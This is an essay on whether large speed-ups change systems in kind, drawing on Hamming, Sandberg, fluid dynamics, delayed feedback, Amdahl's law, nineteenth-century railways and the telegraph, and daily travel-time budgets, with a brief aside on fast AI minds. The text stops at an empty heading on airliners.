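# Do large speed-ups change systems in kind? Transport, software and fast artificial minds

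## What it means for a speed-up to change a system in kind

A speed-up is the factor by which a process gets faster, so a speed-up of 10 means it takes a tenth of the time. Most speed-ups only reduce waiting, but a few seem to produce a different kind of system, which people use for other purposes and can no longer predict in the old way. The question of whether large speed-ups generally do this arises for railways, programming tools and stock markets, and more recently for artificial minds that might think far faster than people.

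### Hamming's factor of ten

Richard Hamming, a mathematician who spent thirty years at Bell Telephone Laboratories and got digital computing going there, thought that large speed-ups do change systems in kind. In *The Art of Doing Science and Engineering*, Hamming (1997) wrote that a tenfold change is usually enough to produce "fundamentally new effects". He was responding to a claim he was sick of hearing, that computers were only large, fast desk calculators and that a person could do by hand whatever the machine did.

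Hamming had used the argument for decades. At a scientific meeting in Denver in December 1961, he told the audience that computers were already a million times faster than hand calculation and a thousand times cheaper, according to the blog post *In 1961 Dr. Richard W. Hamming Predicted The Harmful Effects* (Stuff Nobody Cares About). He used almost the same words as the book in *Digital Filters* (Hamming, 1995), a lecture at the US Naval Postgraduate School. The rule of ten also appears in business writing. Wagen (2023), in *Book Review*, recalls first encountering it in the investor Peter Thiel's *Zero to One*, as the idea that a tenfold improvement makes a new product.

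Hamming's own figures fit the claim less well than one might expect. A person with a desk calculator managed about one operation every twenty seconds. The IBM 701, an early commercial computer, did about a thousand a second, and the fastest single-processor machines of 1990 did about a billion. The total increase is a factor of 20 billion, or slightly more than ten successive tenfold increases. Hamming describes only a handful of upheavals over that range, the main one being that computer simulation took over from laboratory experiment. He pointed out in the same passage that accuracy, reliability and price improved along with speed, and a thousandfold fall in price could explain much of the change by itself. He also granted that it is sometimes hard to decide whether a thing is new. The history of computing therefore supports the weaker claim, that enough speed brings new effects, better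 than the claim that each tenfold increase does.

### Quantity, quality and a test

The idea that a change in degree can become a change in kind is much older than computers. Hegel's example was water, which stays liquid as it warms until, at a certain point, it turns to steam. In *Dialectics of Nature*, Engels made this into a general law, the transformation of quantity into quality. In *Anti-Dühring*, he cited Napoleon's comparison of French cavalry, who rode badly but were disciplined, with Mamelukes, who rode superbly but lacked discipline. Two Mamelukes were more than a match for three Frenchmen, a hundred of each were even, and 1,000 Frenchmen always beat 1,500 Mamelukes.

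In physics the usual reference is Philip Anderson's *More Is Different* (1972), which argues that large collections of particles obey the same basic laws as small ones but need new concepts at every level. Anderson's subject was size, but his opening example depends on time. An ammonia molecule is a small pyramid that flips inside out some 30 billion times a second, so in any lasting state it has no fixed positive and negative ends. A sugar molecule, with about forty atoms, never flips, so the direction of its spiral is permanent and chemists have to know it. The same quantum mechanics governs both molecules, but they differ in how long a flip takes compared with how long anyone observes them.

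Engels expected critics to call the law trivial, but a better objection is that almost any change looks qualitative once somebody has decided to call it that. Marxists Internet Archive's *Encyclopedia of Marxism* defines a qualitative change as one that affects "the very character of the thing", which leaves open who decides what that character was. According to ShiaVault's *Critique of Marxist Philosophy Part 2*, the Iraqi philosopher al-Sadr disputed even the example of water, replying that for science the change from water to steam is as quantitative as the change in temperature. Anderson closed with a joke on the same point, in which Fitzgerald remarks that the rich are different from us and Hemingway answers that yes, they have more money.

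The remedy is to decide beforehand what counts as a change in kind. A speed-up qualifies if it makes new tasks possible, forces people to reorganise the work, or makes the old way of predicting the system fail. Any one of these is enough, and Hamming's career includes an example of each.

Machine calculation made a new task possible in the design of the first atomic bomb. The designers could not test a small version, because a mass of fissile metal is either critical or not, so they simulated one design after another on IBM accounting machines. Firms had to reorganise their accounts when they moved bookkeeping from clerks to machines, just as factories switched from screws and bolts to rivets and welding when they gave up hand fabrication. Speed-ups also made demand harder to predict. Hamming remembered a meeting at which IBM talked of building eighteen of its 701s, and he and the other users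 agreed that eighteen would satisfy the market for years. They underestimated demand because they counted only the calculations that people were already doing. That method was sensible for desk calculators, but the 701 was some 20,000 times faster.

The test leaves some room for argument, because one can always define "task" so narrowly that every improvement creates a new one. But it does rule out some speed-ups under all three headings, such as a clerk adding the same columns for the same ledger in half the time.

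### Speed relative to something else

Sandberg wrote in *There is plenty of time at the bottom*, an essay on faster computing from Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, "If everything speeded up equally, there would be no change." If the trains, the clocks and the passengers' heartbeats all ran at double the rate, nobody could tell. A process has speeded up if it now happens more often relative to other processes, or if it now finishes before some event that used to come first. The relevant measure is therefore the timescale ratio, which is the time one process takes divided by the time taken by another process that it must keep up with or wait for.

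One of Sandberg's examples is Japan's earthquake warning system, which detects the tremor and signals trains to stop before the shock arrives. It works only if the time needed to detect, transmit and react is shorter than the time the wave takes to reach the track. If the ratio of the first time to the second falls from 50 to 5, a tenfold speed-up, the trains still don't stop before the shock. A smaller speed-up that lowers the ratio from 1.2 to 0.8 makes the system work.

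Cars involve several such thresholds. A driver plans a route over a few minutes, and computers could do it in that time by the 1990s. Decisions at the wheel take from seconds to tens of seconds, and according to Sandberg, computers became fast enough to make them in natural surroundings in 2006. An airbag's control unit has 15 to 30 milliseconds to decide, which dedicated electronics could manage in the early 1970s. Once a system had passed its threshold, further speed mostly added convenience or refinement. These cases count against the factor of ten as a general rule, because the effect of a speed-up depends on where the system was relative to its threshold beforehand.

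A ratio can also differ between two places that use the same machines. A missile takes five minutes to travel between Islamabad and Delhi, but about thirty between Moscow and Washington, which is just about long enough for the two governments to talk by telephone.

In practice, the parts of a system rarely speed up equally. Sandberg put the switching speed of computers in 2018 at about five orders of magnitude below the hard limits for ordinary matter. Communication has almost no room left to speed up, because signals in optical fibre already travel at about 70% of the speed of light. A message takes about 14 thousandths of a second to cover 3,000 kilometres of fibre, and in that time a processor running at a billion cycles a second completes 14 million cycles. A processor ten times faster would complete 140 million. The cable's delay would be the same, but the two ends of the system would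 be further apart when measured in processor cycles, which is the measure that matters for the processor's work.

Sandberg gave several reasons why speed has value, some of which lead to a change in kind more readily than others. The simplest is that speed increases output. A faster factory makes more goods and a faster surgeon treats more patients, and the gain is proportional to the speed unless the extra supply lowers the price. Speed also frees time for other uses. Neither benefit requires crossing a threshold, and much of ordinary economic growth consists of such gains.

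Timeliness is different because it depends on the order of events. A diagnosis is far more useful before the disease turns dangerous than after, and a small gain in speed can make it arrive in time.

A weather forecast is useful if it takes hours to compute but useless if it takes years. Getting a result sooner also has value when there is no deadline. Sandberg borrowed the philosopher Nick Bostrom's point that the value of a discovery is the value of having the answer sooner than it would otherwise have come, which is usually less than the value of the answer itself.

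If computers keep improving, postponing a long calculation can make it finish sooner. Suppose their speed doubles every 18 months, and that a job stays on the machine it began on. Waiting w months shortens the run by a factor of 2^(w/18), so waiting helps with any job that would take more than 18/ln 2, or about 26, months on today's computers. For a job that would take ten years, the best plan is to wait 40 months and then buy a computer, which finishes in another 26 months, five and a half years from the start. Here too, the decision depends on a ratio, that of the job's length to the doubling time of computer speed.

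The last reason is better feedback, which is the one that bears most directly on prediction. An unsteady system settles down when its controller becomes fast enough, which Sandberg calls a "cybernetic feedback shift". A helmsman who reacts too slowly, for example, oversteers, and the boat sways from side to side. The shift reverses if the system speeds up and the controller does not. The controller can then become "worse than useless" because it acts on old information. Sandberg also applied this to empires. If an empire's army takes longer to arrive than a rebellious province needs to dig in, the empire will lose the province unless it gives local governors the power to act.

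### Two exact thresholds

Most of these examples rely on rough figures. In a few systems, the threshold can be calculated exactly, and these systems show more clearly what a change in kind is.

Take air flowing steadily past a slender body such as a thin wing. Engineers describe the small disturbance that the body makes by a potential φ, a function whose slopes give the extra velocity of the air in each direction. With x measured along the flow and y across it, and with subscripts for second derivatives, the potential satisfies

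(1 − M²)φxx + φyy = 0

where M, the Mach number, is the speed of the flow divided by the speed of sound. M is itself a timescale ratio: the time a pressure signal takes to travel the length of the body, over the time the air takes to travel the same length.

When M is below 1, both terms have positive coefficients and the equation is elliptic, which means that the solution at every point depends on conditions around the whole boundary. Pressure signals travel faster than the stream, so they reach the air ahead of the wing and it begins to part before the wing arrives. When M is above 1, the coefficient of φxx is negative and the equation becomes hyperbolic, the type that describes waves. The stream now carries pressure signals downstream faster than they can travel upstream. Disturbances spread only downstream, along lines whose angle to the flow has the sine 1/M (30 degrees at M = 2), so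 the air ahead of the wing stays undisturbed until the wing arrives. Below the speed of sound, an engineer must therefore solve for the whole flow at once, whereas above it she can start at the nose and work back.

Between M = 0.05 and M = 0.5 the speed rises tenfold, and the coefficient 1 − M² only slips from 0.9975 to 0.75. The flow remains of the same type. Between M = 0.8 and M = 1.2 the speed rises by half, and the coefficient goes from 0.36 to −0.44. (Very close to M = 1 the terms that this equation leaves out become important, so it is a good guide only at some distance on either side.)

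The other example is a correction that comes late. Let x be an error, such as a boat's distance from its course, and suppose that someone corrects it at a rate proportional to its size but sees it only after a delay τ:

x′(t) = −k x(t − τ)

The constant k measures how fast the correcting process runs. With no delay, a larger k makes the error die away sooner. With a delay τ, errors die out only if k is below a limit, and they grow if it is above. At the limit, the error swings back and forth forever without growing or shrinking, so x = e^(iωt). Substituting this gives iω = −k e^(−iωτ), which holds when ωτ = π/2 and ω = k. The limit is therefore kτ = π/2, or about 1.57.

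Suppose the delay is one second and the error has been 1 for the second before the start. With k = 0.5 per second, kτ is 0.5, and the error falls to 0.5 after one second, 0.125 after two and about −0.02 after three. If the correction runs ten times faster, with k = 5, and the delay stays the same, the error is −4 after one second, 3.5 after two, about 15 after three and about −47 after four. Each correction is based on the error observed one second earlier, so it is wrong for the error that exists when it takes effect.

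This equation also makes Sandberg's opening point exact. If time is measured in units of the delay, k and τ appear only as the product kτ. If the correction runs ten times faster and the delay also shrinks tenfold, kτ is 0.5 again and the boat behaves as before, only ten times faster. If only the delay shrinks, a designer can use designs that the longer delay ruled out. Hamming mentions aircraft, unstable by design, that diverge too fast for an unaided pilot to control but fly perfectly well when a computer makes the corrections.

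### The part that does not speed up

Both thresholds concern processes that run side by side. In much other work, one step has to wait for another, and the usual obstacle is a bottleneck, a step that does not speed up and so limits the whole. The formula for this limit is named after Gene Amdahl, a computer designer who in 1967 discussed how much a task gains from extra processors.

Say that a job takes one unit of time, and that a fraction p of that time goes to work which becomes s times faster. The rest, 1 − p, takes as long as ever. The new total is (1 − p) + p/s, so the speed-up of the whole job is

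1/((1 − p) + p/s)

If 80% of a job runs 1,000 times faster, the new time is 0.2 + 0.0008 = 0.2008 of the original, so the whole job runs just under 5 times faster. Speeding up the same 80% only tenfold would make the whole job about 3.6 times faster, and no improvement in that part can make it more than 5 times faster. For the whole job to reach Hamming's factor of ten, the part that improves must take up at least 90% of the original time.

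How much of a job can be sped up depends on which steps must wait for others. In Sandberg's example, one processor adding 1,024 numbers needs 1,023 additions, one after another. Enough processors working together can add the numbers in pairs, then add the results in pairs, and so on, finishing in ten rounds. Other calculations can't be divided this way. To work out the paths of three bodies that attract one another, a computer must calculate each moment from the one before, so extra processors help little. Sandberg calls the longest chain of steps that must follow one another the critical path, and it limits the speed of the whole job however many processors share the work.

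Amdahl's law limits the overall gain from a local speed-up, to a factor of five in the worked case, but it assumes that the job stays the same, and people seldom leave it so. After the speed-up, the slow fifth of the job takes up 99.6% of the remaining time. Anybody who wants to go faster has to drop that part, do it less often, or redesign the product so that it no longer needs it. Hamming made a similar observation about mechanisation, which in his experience succeeded when people aimed at an equivalent product and failed when they insisted on an identical one. A bottleneck can therefore limit the measured speed-up and still lead people to reorganise the work, which is one of the three marks of a change in kind.

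The speed-ups at issue range from less than tenfold to a millionfold. The early railways ran at a few times the speed of a stagecoach. Computers in 1961 were a million times faster than hand calculation, by Hamming's estimate. Some discussions of AI use the same figure for the extreme case of what Bostrom calls speed superintelligence, a mind that can do everything a human mind can do, but much faster. At that speed, a mind would get through a year of human thought in about half a minute. If it asked a human colleague a question and the answer took one minute, it would wait almost two years by its own clock.

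## Railways and the telegraph

The first trains were only a few times faster than the coaches they replaced, well short of Hamming's factor of ten. Yet many historians trace the modern company, with its salaried managers and regional divisions, to the difficulty of running trains. Approximate speeds in the 1830s and 1840s were as follows.

| | Miles per hour | Hours to cover 150 miles |
|---|---|---|
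| Freight wagon | 2 | 75 |
| Canal passenger boat | 4 | 38 |
| Stagecoach, American road | 6 | 25 |
| Mail coach, good British road | 9 | 17 |
| American freight train | 12 | 13 |
| American passenger train | 20 | 8 |

The coach between Liverpool and Manchester took a little over four hours, and the first trains, in 1830, took about two. The mail coach from London to Edinburgh took about 45 hours, and a train around 1850 took about 12. The speed-up was largest where the roads were worst. Travelling from New York to Chicago took about three weeks in 1830 and two days in 1857, a tenfold reduction, but the earlier journey involved boats, bad roads and nights at inns.

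The telegraph sped up messages far more than railways sped up travel. In 1860, Pony Express riders took about ten days to carry a letter from Missouri to California. A telegraph line put them out of business in October 1861. If a message took ten minutes to get through the relay stations, it arrived about 1,440 times faster than a letter carried by the riders.

American railways ran steam trains for about twenty years before they used the telegraph to direct them. In those years, nothing could carry news of a train faster than another train. A man on a good horse could overtake a coach with a warning, but not a locomotive. The relevant timescale ratio is the time a warning takes to cover a distance divided by the time the vehicle takes. It was below 1 for coaches, rose above 1 with steam, and fell close to zero with the telegraph.

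### Why the old methods failed on a single track

The business historian Alfred Chandler connected speed with control in *The Visible Hand* (1977). In *The railroads* (1995), a reprinted chapter of that book, he explains that the earliest railways used horses, and their owners could often let other people run vehicles on the rails, as on a canal or turnpike. Once much faster steam locomotives replaced horses, a single headquarters had to control all movements, if only to prevent accidents. The need was greatest in the United States, where nearly all railways had only one line of track.

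Trains on a single track can pass each other only at a siding, whereas coaches on a road can steer round each other. When horses pulled the wagons, this was only a nuisance, because drivers who met could see each other and stop, and one of them would back up.

That method works only if trains can stop within the distance their drivers can see. A train moving at speed v, with brakes that slow it at a rate a, needs a distance of v²/2a to stop, so two trains approaching each other at the same speed need v²/a between them. Early trains had poor brakes, which brakemen applied by hand, car by car. If these slowed a train by 0.3 metres per second every second, two horse-drawn trains at 6 miles an hour would need 24 metres, and two steam trains at 20 miles an hour would need about 266. On a curve that limits the view to 200 metres, the horse-drawn trains would stop in time but the steam trains would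 collide, even if the brakemen reacted instantly. The threshold on that curve is about 17 miles an hour. Making the trains just over three times faster increases the stopping distance elevenfold, so drivers on that curve can no longer prevent a collision by watching for oncoming trains.

The crews therefore had to know in advance where they would meet. They could work this out from a timetable if their watches agreed. At 20 miles an hour, a watch that is five minutes slow puts a train more than a mile and a half from where the other crew expects it. Margins were sometimes less than five minutes. At Valley Falls, Rhode Island, in August 1853, a conductor took an excursion train onto a stretch of single track with four minutes to clear it, though the timetable required five. The train collided with another, and fourteen people died.

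Late trains were the harder problem. A crew waiting at a siding for an overdue train could not find out whether it was round the next bend or had broken down thirty miles away. The safe rule was to wait, but a train that waited an hour was then an hour late for its meeting with the next train, and the delay spread along the line.

### The Western Railroad, 1841

The Western Railroad ran more than 150 miles across Massachusetts from Worcester towards Albany. According to *Western RR*, from Twain's Geography, construction began in 1837 and trains reached Springfield, on the Connecticut River, in October 1839. The western half, through the Berkshire Hills, opened in stages in 1841. On 5 October of that year, two of the company's passenger trains collided head-on, killing a conductor and a passenger and injuring seventeen others.

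In Chandler's account, the company's response to the public outcry produced the first carefully defined internal organisation in an American business. The directors split the line into three divisions. In each, an assistant master of transportation was in charge of the trains and reported to a master of transportation at headquarters, who reported to the superintendent. Track repair and engine repair had separate reporting lines. Only headquarters could change the timetable, and no change took effect until headquarters knew that everyone concerned had received and understood the new times. *The Industrial Revolution and the Crisis of Control* (2008), a blog summary of a book by the sociologist James Beniger, adds that the Western used synchronised watches to control its trains and set rules for collecting data.

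These measures match the weaknesses of timetable working quite closely. Synchronised watches dealt with crews who disagreed about the time, and the confirmation rule dealt with crews using different timetables. The Western made its trains safer by reducing how much anyone needed to find out while the trains were moving, not by making messages travel faster.

### Orders by wire and a common clock

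Trains still had to wait for each other. RailsWest's *Telegraph Enables More Flexible Train Order Operation* describes how Charles Minot, superintendent of the New York and Erie Railroad, lost patience with this in 1851, when his train was standing at a station for an overdue train coming the other way. Minot telegraphed Goshen, fourteen miles to the west, and learned that the other train had not left. After ordering the agent there to hold it, he wrote an order for his own engineer to proceed "regardless of opposing train." The engineer, Isaac Lewis, refused twice because the order broke the rule on waiting times, and went to sit in the last seat of the last car. Minot drove the train to Goshen himself.

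At 20 miles an hour, a train takes 42 minutes to cover those fourteen miles, whereas the telegraphed question and answer took a few minutes at most. For the first time, someone could learn where a train was soon enough to change what the other train did. The Erie soon adopted telegraphed train orders, and railways all over the country followed within a few years. When a train ran late, a dispatcher at a central desk could now move its meeting with another train to a different siding. This created a new danger, because an order that reached only one of the two trains was worse than no order. By 1891 train dispatching had its own manual, J. A. Anderson's *The Train Wire*, with separate chapters on the dispatcher, the operator, the transmission and recording of orders, and the forms that orders had to take.

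Railway managers disagreed about whether the telegraph was essential. Schwantes's *At War With Time and Space* describes how, during the Civil War, Daniel McCallum, who ran the Union's military railways, used it to supervise trains and alter their movements. His colleague Herman Haupt scoffed at this and ran trains from the field to a strict timetable. The two men's trains were equally fast. A timetable was enough to keep trains apart, and the telegraph mainly recovered the hours wasted by running to one.

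Timetables also led people who never took a train to reset their clocks, one of the railways' widest effects outside transport. Towns had set their clocks by the sun, which reaches its highest point four minutes later for each degree of longitude west, so Bristol was about ten minutes behind London. Coach passengers could ignore the difference because their journey took half a day or more and seldom ran to the minute, but railway staff had to agree on when a train was due. The Great Western Railway adopted London time in 1840 and most British railways had followed by 1848, though Parliament did not make it the legal time until 1880. American railways kept about fifty different times until 18 November 1883, when they adopted zones an hour apart, which Congress wrote into law in 1918.

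### Fifty miles and five hundred

Before the war McCallum had been general superintendent of the Erie, which had a different problem. Like other large railways, it was in financial trouble, while small ones made money. In his report to the Erie's stockholders, published in 1856, McCallum attributed this to management. He argued that the superintendent of a fifty-mile line could be out on it constantly, know every employee and settle each question as it came up, so even a poor system might work tolerably well. On a line of five hundred miles the superintendent could do none of this, and McCallum judged the methods of a short line "entirely inadequate to the wants of a long one."

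McCallum split the Erie into divisions of manageable size, each run by a superintendent who sent detailed reports to headquarters. His chart, *New York and Erie Railroad diagram representing a plan of organization*, shows how the company divided its duties in September 1855 and the number and class of employees in each department. It may be the first organisation chart of an American business. The plan also included the telegraph, and McCallum maintained that a single track with a telegraph was safer and more efficient than a double track without one.

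His argument is about length, and the promoters of the Erie Railroad had faced it before any track was laid. According to the Catskill Archive, people in 1831 generally thought five hundred miles of railway was too much for one company to build, and that December a convention at Binghamton approved a plan for two companies.

### Speed, length and traffic

In *The Control Revolution*, Beniger (1986) traced these changes to speed. He argued that until industrialisation even the largest economies ran at a human pace, helped only a little by animals, wind and water. Steam then sped up the whole flow of materials, from extraction to the final customer, while the means of handling information changed little. He called the result a crisis of control, a period in which goods and vehicles moved too fast for the people responsible to keep track of them. As with the boat in the previous section, the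 process had sped up but corrections still came with the old delay. Bureaucracy, the telegraph, the typewriter and eventually the computer were, in his account, responses to this crisis.

The reviewer Cosma Shalizi restates the cause as flows that are both huge and fast, and their size may explain much of the effect. Some of Beniger's examples have little to do with speed. Speed does matter in fatal wrecks, but he also cites freight cars that went missing for months at a time. Those cars got lost because there were too many for the clerks to track.

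A small calculation helps to separate the causes. Suppose that n trains a day leave each end of a single-track line, evenly spaced round the clock, and that the line is L miles long and the speed v miles an hour. Each journey takes T = L/v hours. A train meets every opposing train that sets out less than T hours before or after it does, which comes to 2T × n/24 trains. For all n trains, the number of meetings a day is

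n²L/(12v)

With three trains each way per day on 150 miles of track at 20 miles an hour, opposing trains meet between five and six times a day. Doubling the traffic raises this to more than 22, while lengthening the line to 500 miles instead raises it to about 19. The 150-mile line would also have about 19 meetings a day at 6 miles an hour, the speed of a horse-drawn train. More traffic and longer lines therefore created more occasions for something to go wrong. Higher speed reduced the number of meetings, but it also left crews unable to put things right when they met.

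The historical comparisons mostly support this. British trains were at least as fast as American ones, but British main lines usually had two tracks, so opposing trains did not normally share a track. Head-on collisions therefore resulted from speed and single track together. McCallum's fifty-mile line ran trains about as fast as the Erie's without divisions or written reports, which suggests that speed alone did not create the managerial hierarchy. In an earlier article, Chandler (1965) gave more weight to scale, tracing the new methods to the problems of raising capital, operating a widely dispersed plant and supervising thousands of specialised workers.

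The US Army is the best evidence that an organisation can develop such a hierarchy without any speed-up. *Imperial Origins of the Large Corporation* (2025) argues that the War Department had every feature of Chandler's modern enterprise by the time merchants took an interest in railways in the late 1820s. It had separate units under salaried career managers, divisions and departments, and a regular system of reports. It managed tens of thousands of people across thousands of miles, at the pace of horses and boats. The article also shows how these methods could have spread to the railways. Between 1824 and 1838, the Army lent engineers trained at West Point to public and private projects, including the Baltimore and Ohio Railroad. The Western's chief engineer, George Washington Whistler, had also trained at West Point. If the railways borrowed their hierarchy from the Army, speed was at most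 their reason for adopting it.

Richard White's history *Railroaded*, as reviewed in La Vie des idées' *Disorder in Modernity* (2011), finds disorder inside the companies Chandler admired. Thomas Scott, the leading executive of the Pennsylvania Railroad, was a salaried manager in one place and an investor in another, so it is hard to separate professional managers from reckless speculators.

Speed is a good explanation for central control of trains, strict timetables and common time, but the length of the lines and the amount of traffic better explain divisional superintendents and their reports. The two explanations aren't fully independent, because speed helped make long lines worth building. A 500-mile trip would take 25 hours at the speed of an early train and 83 hours at the speed of an American coach, and few passengers would have paid for the slower trip.

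### What the railways were worth

Economists' estimates of the effect of railways on the American economy in 1890 range from under 3% of national output to more than a quarter.

Robert Fogel framed the debate in *Railroads and American Economic Growth* (1964) by asking how much more it would have cost to move the goods of 1890 by wagon, river and canal instead of by train. He called the extra cost the social saving. Speed affects only one part of this calculation, the cost of the larger stocks that merchants would have needed to cover slow boats and frozen canals. Fogel also counted the value of farmland too far from water to be worth working without railways. The total came to 2.7% of output. He regarded such a figure as an upper limit because it assumes the same goods would have moved over the same routes, when without railways people would have shipped less and grown things closer to home.

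A later method starts from land prices. Donaldson and Hornbeck (2013), in *Railroads and American Economic Growth*, built a database of railways and waterways and calculated the cheapest freight route between every pair of counties. They summed up each county's position in a single number, its market access, which is roughly

MA = Σ N_d / τ_d^θ

Here N_d is the population of another county d, τ_d is the cost factor for trading with it, and θ measures how sharply trade falls as costs rise. If θ is 8, a 10% rise in the cost factor cuts that county's weight by more than half. This measure captures the effect of a new line hundreds of miles away, which a count of local stations would miss. Between 1870 and 1890, each 1% gain in market access was associated with a gain of about 1.1% in the value of a county's farmland. By this estimate, removing every railway in 1890 would have cut the total value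 of farmland by 64%. More canals would have offset 13% of that loss, and better country roads 20%.

Land was only part of the economy, so a 64% fall in its value meant a much smaller proportional loss overall. The final version of the paper, Donaldson and Hornbeck (2016), put the yearly loss at 3.2% of national output, nearly the same as the figure Fogel had reached by a quite different method.

*Growth Off the Rails* (Hornbeck and Rotemberg, 2024) challenged an assumption shared by the two methods, that every business already used labour and materials up to the point where the last dollar spent brought in exactly one dollar. If that were true, a railway that drew more workers and materials into a county would add nothing beyond the saving on transport. But census returns showed that manufacturers in the average county spent about 80 cents on inputs for every dollar of revenue. Hornbeck and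 Rotemberg took this as a sign that firms were producing too little, perhaps because they could not borrow or because they kept prices high. If a new line leads firms to spend another $80 on inputs and they sell the product for $100, the economy gains $20 that does not show up in transport costs or land prices.

Holding the country's population fixed, they estimated that losing all railways would have lowered national productivity (the value of output less the cost of inputs) by 5.5% of output. This loss is in addition to Fogel's 2.7%, so the total is about three times his estimate. When they instead assumed that workers would have stayed away until those who remained were as well off as before, the estimated loss was 27%. In an earlier version of the work, this figure was 25%, according to ITIF (2020), a technology policy institute.

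The 27% loss comes from a scenario in which the United States of 1890 has 65.8% fewer people, with workers no poorer than they actually were. The size of the loss depends heavily on the gap between what inputs cost and the value of what they produce. Hornbeck and Rotemberg measured this gap in manufacturing and assumed that farming had one too. Without a gap outside manufacturing, the loss is 16.5%, and without any gap at all it is zero by construction. But their estimate of lost land value is worth 3.5% of output a year, close to the earlier 3.2%. The dispute is therefore much more about how much the extra activity was worth than about how far the railways spread it.

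None of these figures isolates the effect of speed. They compare a country with railways to one without, and most of the difference comes from freight rates and from places that boats could not reach. A large effect can also be growth without a change in kind, as it was for the average county. Hornbeck and Rotemberg found that better access brought a county more factories of about the same size, with no general shift from farming to manufacturing and no clear gain in a factory's output from given inputs.

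But averages can hide the firms that changed most. In 1878 Gustavus Swift, a wholesale butcher who had moved to Chicago, sent an experimental shipment of dressed meat east in a refrigerated railway car. The meat could last a journey of a few days, but not one of three weeks. Fast trains were not enough, however. Swift also had to build cold stores at the other end, hire his own sales force and advertise to counter local butchers who told customers that meat killed a thousand miles away was unhealthy. His company came to control every step from the stockyard to the shop, with a separate department for each.

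## Daily journeys and airliners

Fast trains let a Chicago butcher sell fresh meat a thousand miles away, but faster transport seems to have barely changed how long people spend travelling each day. People who go everywhere on foot and people who drive both average about an hour. Airliners, by contrast, are hardly any faster now than they were around 1960.

### The hour and the city

Bertrand Russell noticed the pattern long ago. In Futility Closet's account, *Marchetti's Constant* (2025), he remarked that a person who would once have walked half an hour to work still needed half an hour, because having a vehicle had led him to live further away. In the 1970s Yacov Zahavi, a transport analyst at the World Bank, supported the idea with surveys. According to *A Review and Discussion of the Literature on Travel Time and Money*, Zahavi's group put average travel time at about 1.1 hours a day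 per traveller and claimed that it was stable across places and over time.

Marchetti (1994), in *Anthropological Invariants in Travel Behavior*, used the hour of daily travel to explain the size of settlements. Someone who walks at 5 kilometres an hour and wants to be home within the hour can go 2.5 kilometres out. A circle of that radius covers about 20 square kilometres, close to the 22 square kilometres of an average Greek village's territory. Marchetti also wrote that no large city before 1800 had walls more than 5 kilometres across. However, the walls of Chang'an, the capital of Tang China, ran for nearly 10 kilometres from east to west.

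If people travel for T hours a day at speed v, spending half that time going out and half coming back, they can reach a radius of vT/2 and an area of π(vT/2)². With T fixed at one hour, the area grows as the square of the speed. At 25 kilometres an hour, five times walking pace, the radius is 12.5 kilometres and the area is 491 square kilometres, 25 times what a walker can reach.

This assumes that people can travel equally fast in every direction. Suppose the only fast transport is a single straight tram line, with no waiting, and that passengers walk from wherever they get off. Someone who lives on the line can still get 12.5 kilometres along it, but the area they can reach in half an hour is a long diamond of about 64 square kilometres, only 3.2 times the walker's. Trams therefore favoured cities that stretched along the lines, while cars made it practical to live in the gaps between them.

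In Marchetti's account, Berlin had a radius of 2.5 kilometres in 1800, which grew to about 20 kilometres as horse trams, electric trams, underground trains and cars came in. This eightfold increase, which made the area 64 times larger, matches the increase in speed from walking pace to an average of 40 kilometres an hour by car. It doesn't prove that speed caused the growth, because Berlin's population was also rising, and the need for more room could itself have been a reason to build trams.

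Marchetti also supposed that the new space would fill up. Ancient Rome had about a million people on 20 square kilometres, and he calculated that a city whose people travelled eight times faster could hold around 60 million at the same density. He expected Mexico City to level off at about 50 million, but it now has fewer than half that many, even with its suburbs. People used much of the extra area to live further apart, which no one could have predicted from speed and travel time alone.

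Faster travel thus reorganised the city but left the traveller's day much the same. People lived farther from work, and shops moved to the outskirts. The result can be called a change in kind if one is describing Berlin's layout, but not a commuter's daily schedule.

### How constant the hour is

Zahavi wanted to use the hour for forecasting. Most transport models of the time predicted separate trips, but the model in Zahavi (1979), *The 'UMOT' Project*, started from travellers, each with a daily budget of time and money. With both limits, a speed-up does little for people who can't afford to use more of the faster transport. If someone has an hour and 75 cents and wants to cover as much distance as possible, a bus that goes 15 kilometres an hour and costs 10 cents a kilometre will take them 7.5 kilometres in half an hour. They can walk another 2.5 in the remaining half-hour, for a total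 of 10 kilometres. If the bus becomes twice as fast at the same fare, the total rises only to 11.25 kilometres, because the money still runs out after 7.5 kilometres by bus and they have to walk the rest.

The daily hour of travel also matters for judging new roads. Planners usually put a value on the minutes a road saves on existing trips. If people travel for a fixed hour, they will spend those minutes travelling further, and the benefit is whatever they find at the new destinations. Joly, reviewing Zahavi's conjecture, describes this as reinvesting the saved time in new trips. Slower traffic would likewise limit where people can go more than it would lengthen their travel time, and *Traveltime Budgets and Mobility in Urban Areas* urged "extreme care" in evaluating speed reductions for this reason.

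The evidence for a constant travel-time budget is weaker for smaller groups. *TTB or not TTB, that is the question* (2004) compared more than two dozen studies and concluded that travel time is not constant "except, perhaps, at the most aggregate level". Travel time varies between individuals, and their measurable characteristics partly explain the differences. Satellite tracking of cars in 24 Italian cities shows that average daily driving time also varies between cities.

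The average can be stable even if people's travel times differ widely. If one person travels for 20 minutes a day and another for 100, their average is an hour, although neither travels for an hour. Stopher and Zhang tracked individuals by satellite and found some stability, especially in each person's average over two weeks. Averaging would produce some of that stability in any data. If a person's daily total typically varies by 40 minutes either way, and each day is independent of the last, the two-week average varies by only 40/√14, or about 11 minutes. A person's average may also be steady but quite different from their neighbours'.

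Researchers also disagree about the cause. Marchetti thought it was instinct, and mentioned that even prisoners serving life sentences walk for an hour a day. This is weak evidence, because prisons usually decide when inmates may go outside. Travel diaries covering eight years suggest that working life is the cause instead. Travel on working days is regular, leisure travel varies much more, and the average is steady mainly because most days are working days.

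A simple calculation shows that people could keep to a fixed travel time without either an instinct or a fixed working day. Suppose that each doubling of the distance someone can cover in a day is worth the same to them, and that each hour of travel costs them c in effort and lost time. They then choose T to make

a ln(vT) − cT

as large as possible, where a measures how much they value distance. The best choice is T = a/c, which does not depend on v at all. If extra distance lost its value more quickly than this, faster transport would shorten the travelling day, and if it lost its value more slowly, people would travel for longer. The formula also implies that people travel for longer when travelling is more pleasant, since c is then smaller. An instinct for one hour would give no reason to expect that.

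These criticisms weaken the claim that daily travel time is a universal constant much more than the claim that people use extra speed to travel farther. If Berliners had become eight times faster but still made the journeys of 1800, their hour of daily travel would have shrunk to seven and a half minutes. The critics found real variation between people and between cities, but no city's average is anywhere near that low.

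### Why airliners stopped getting faster

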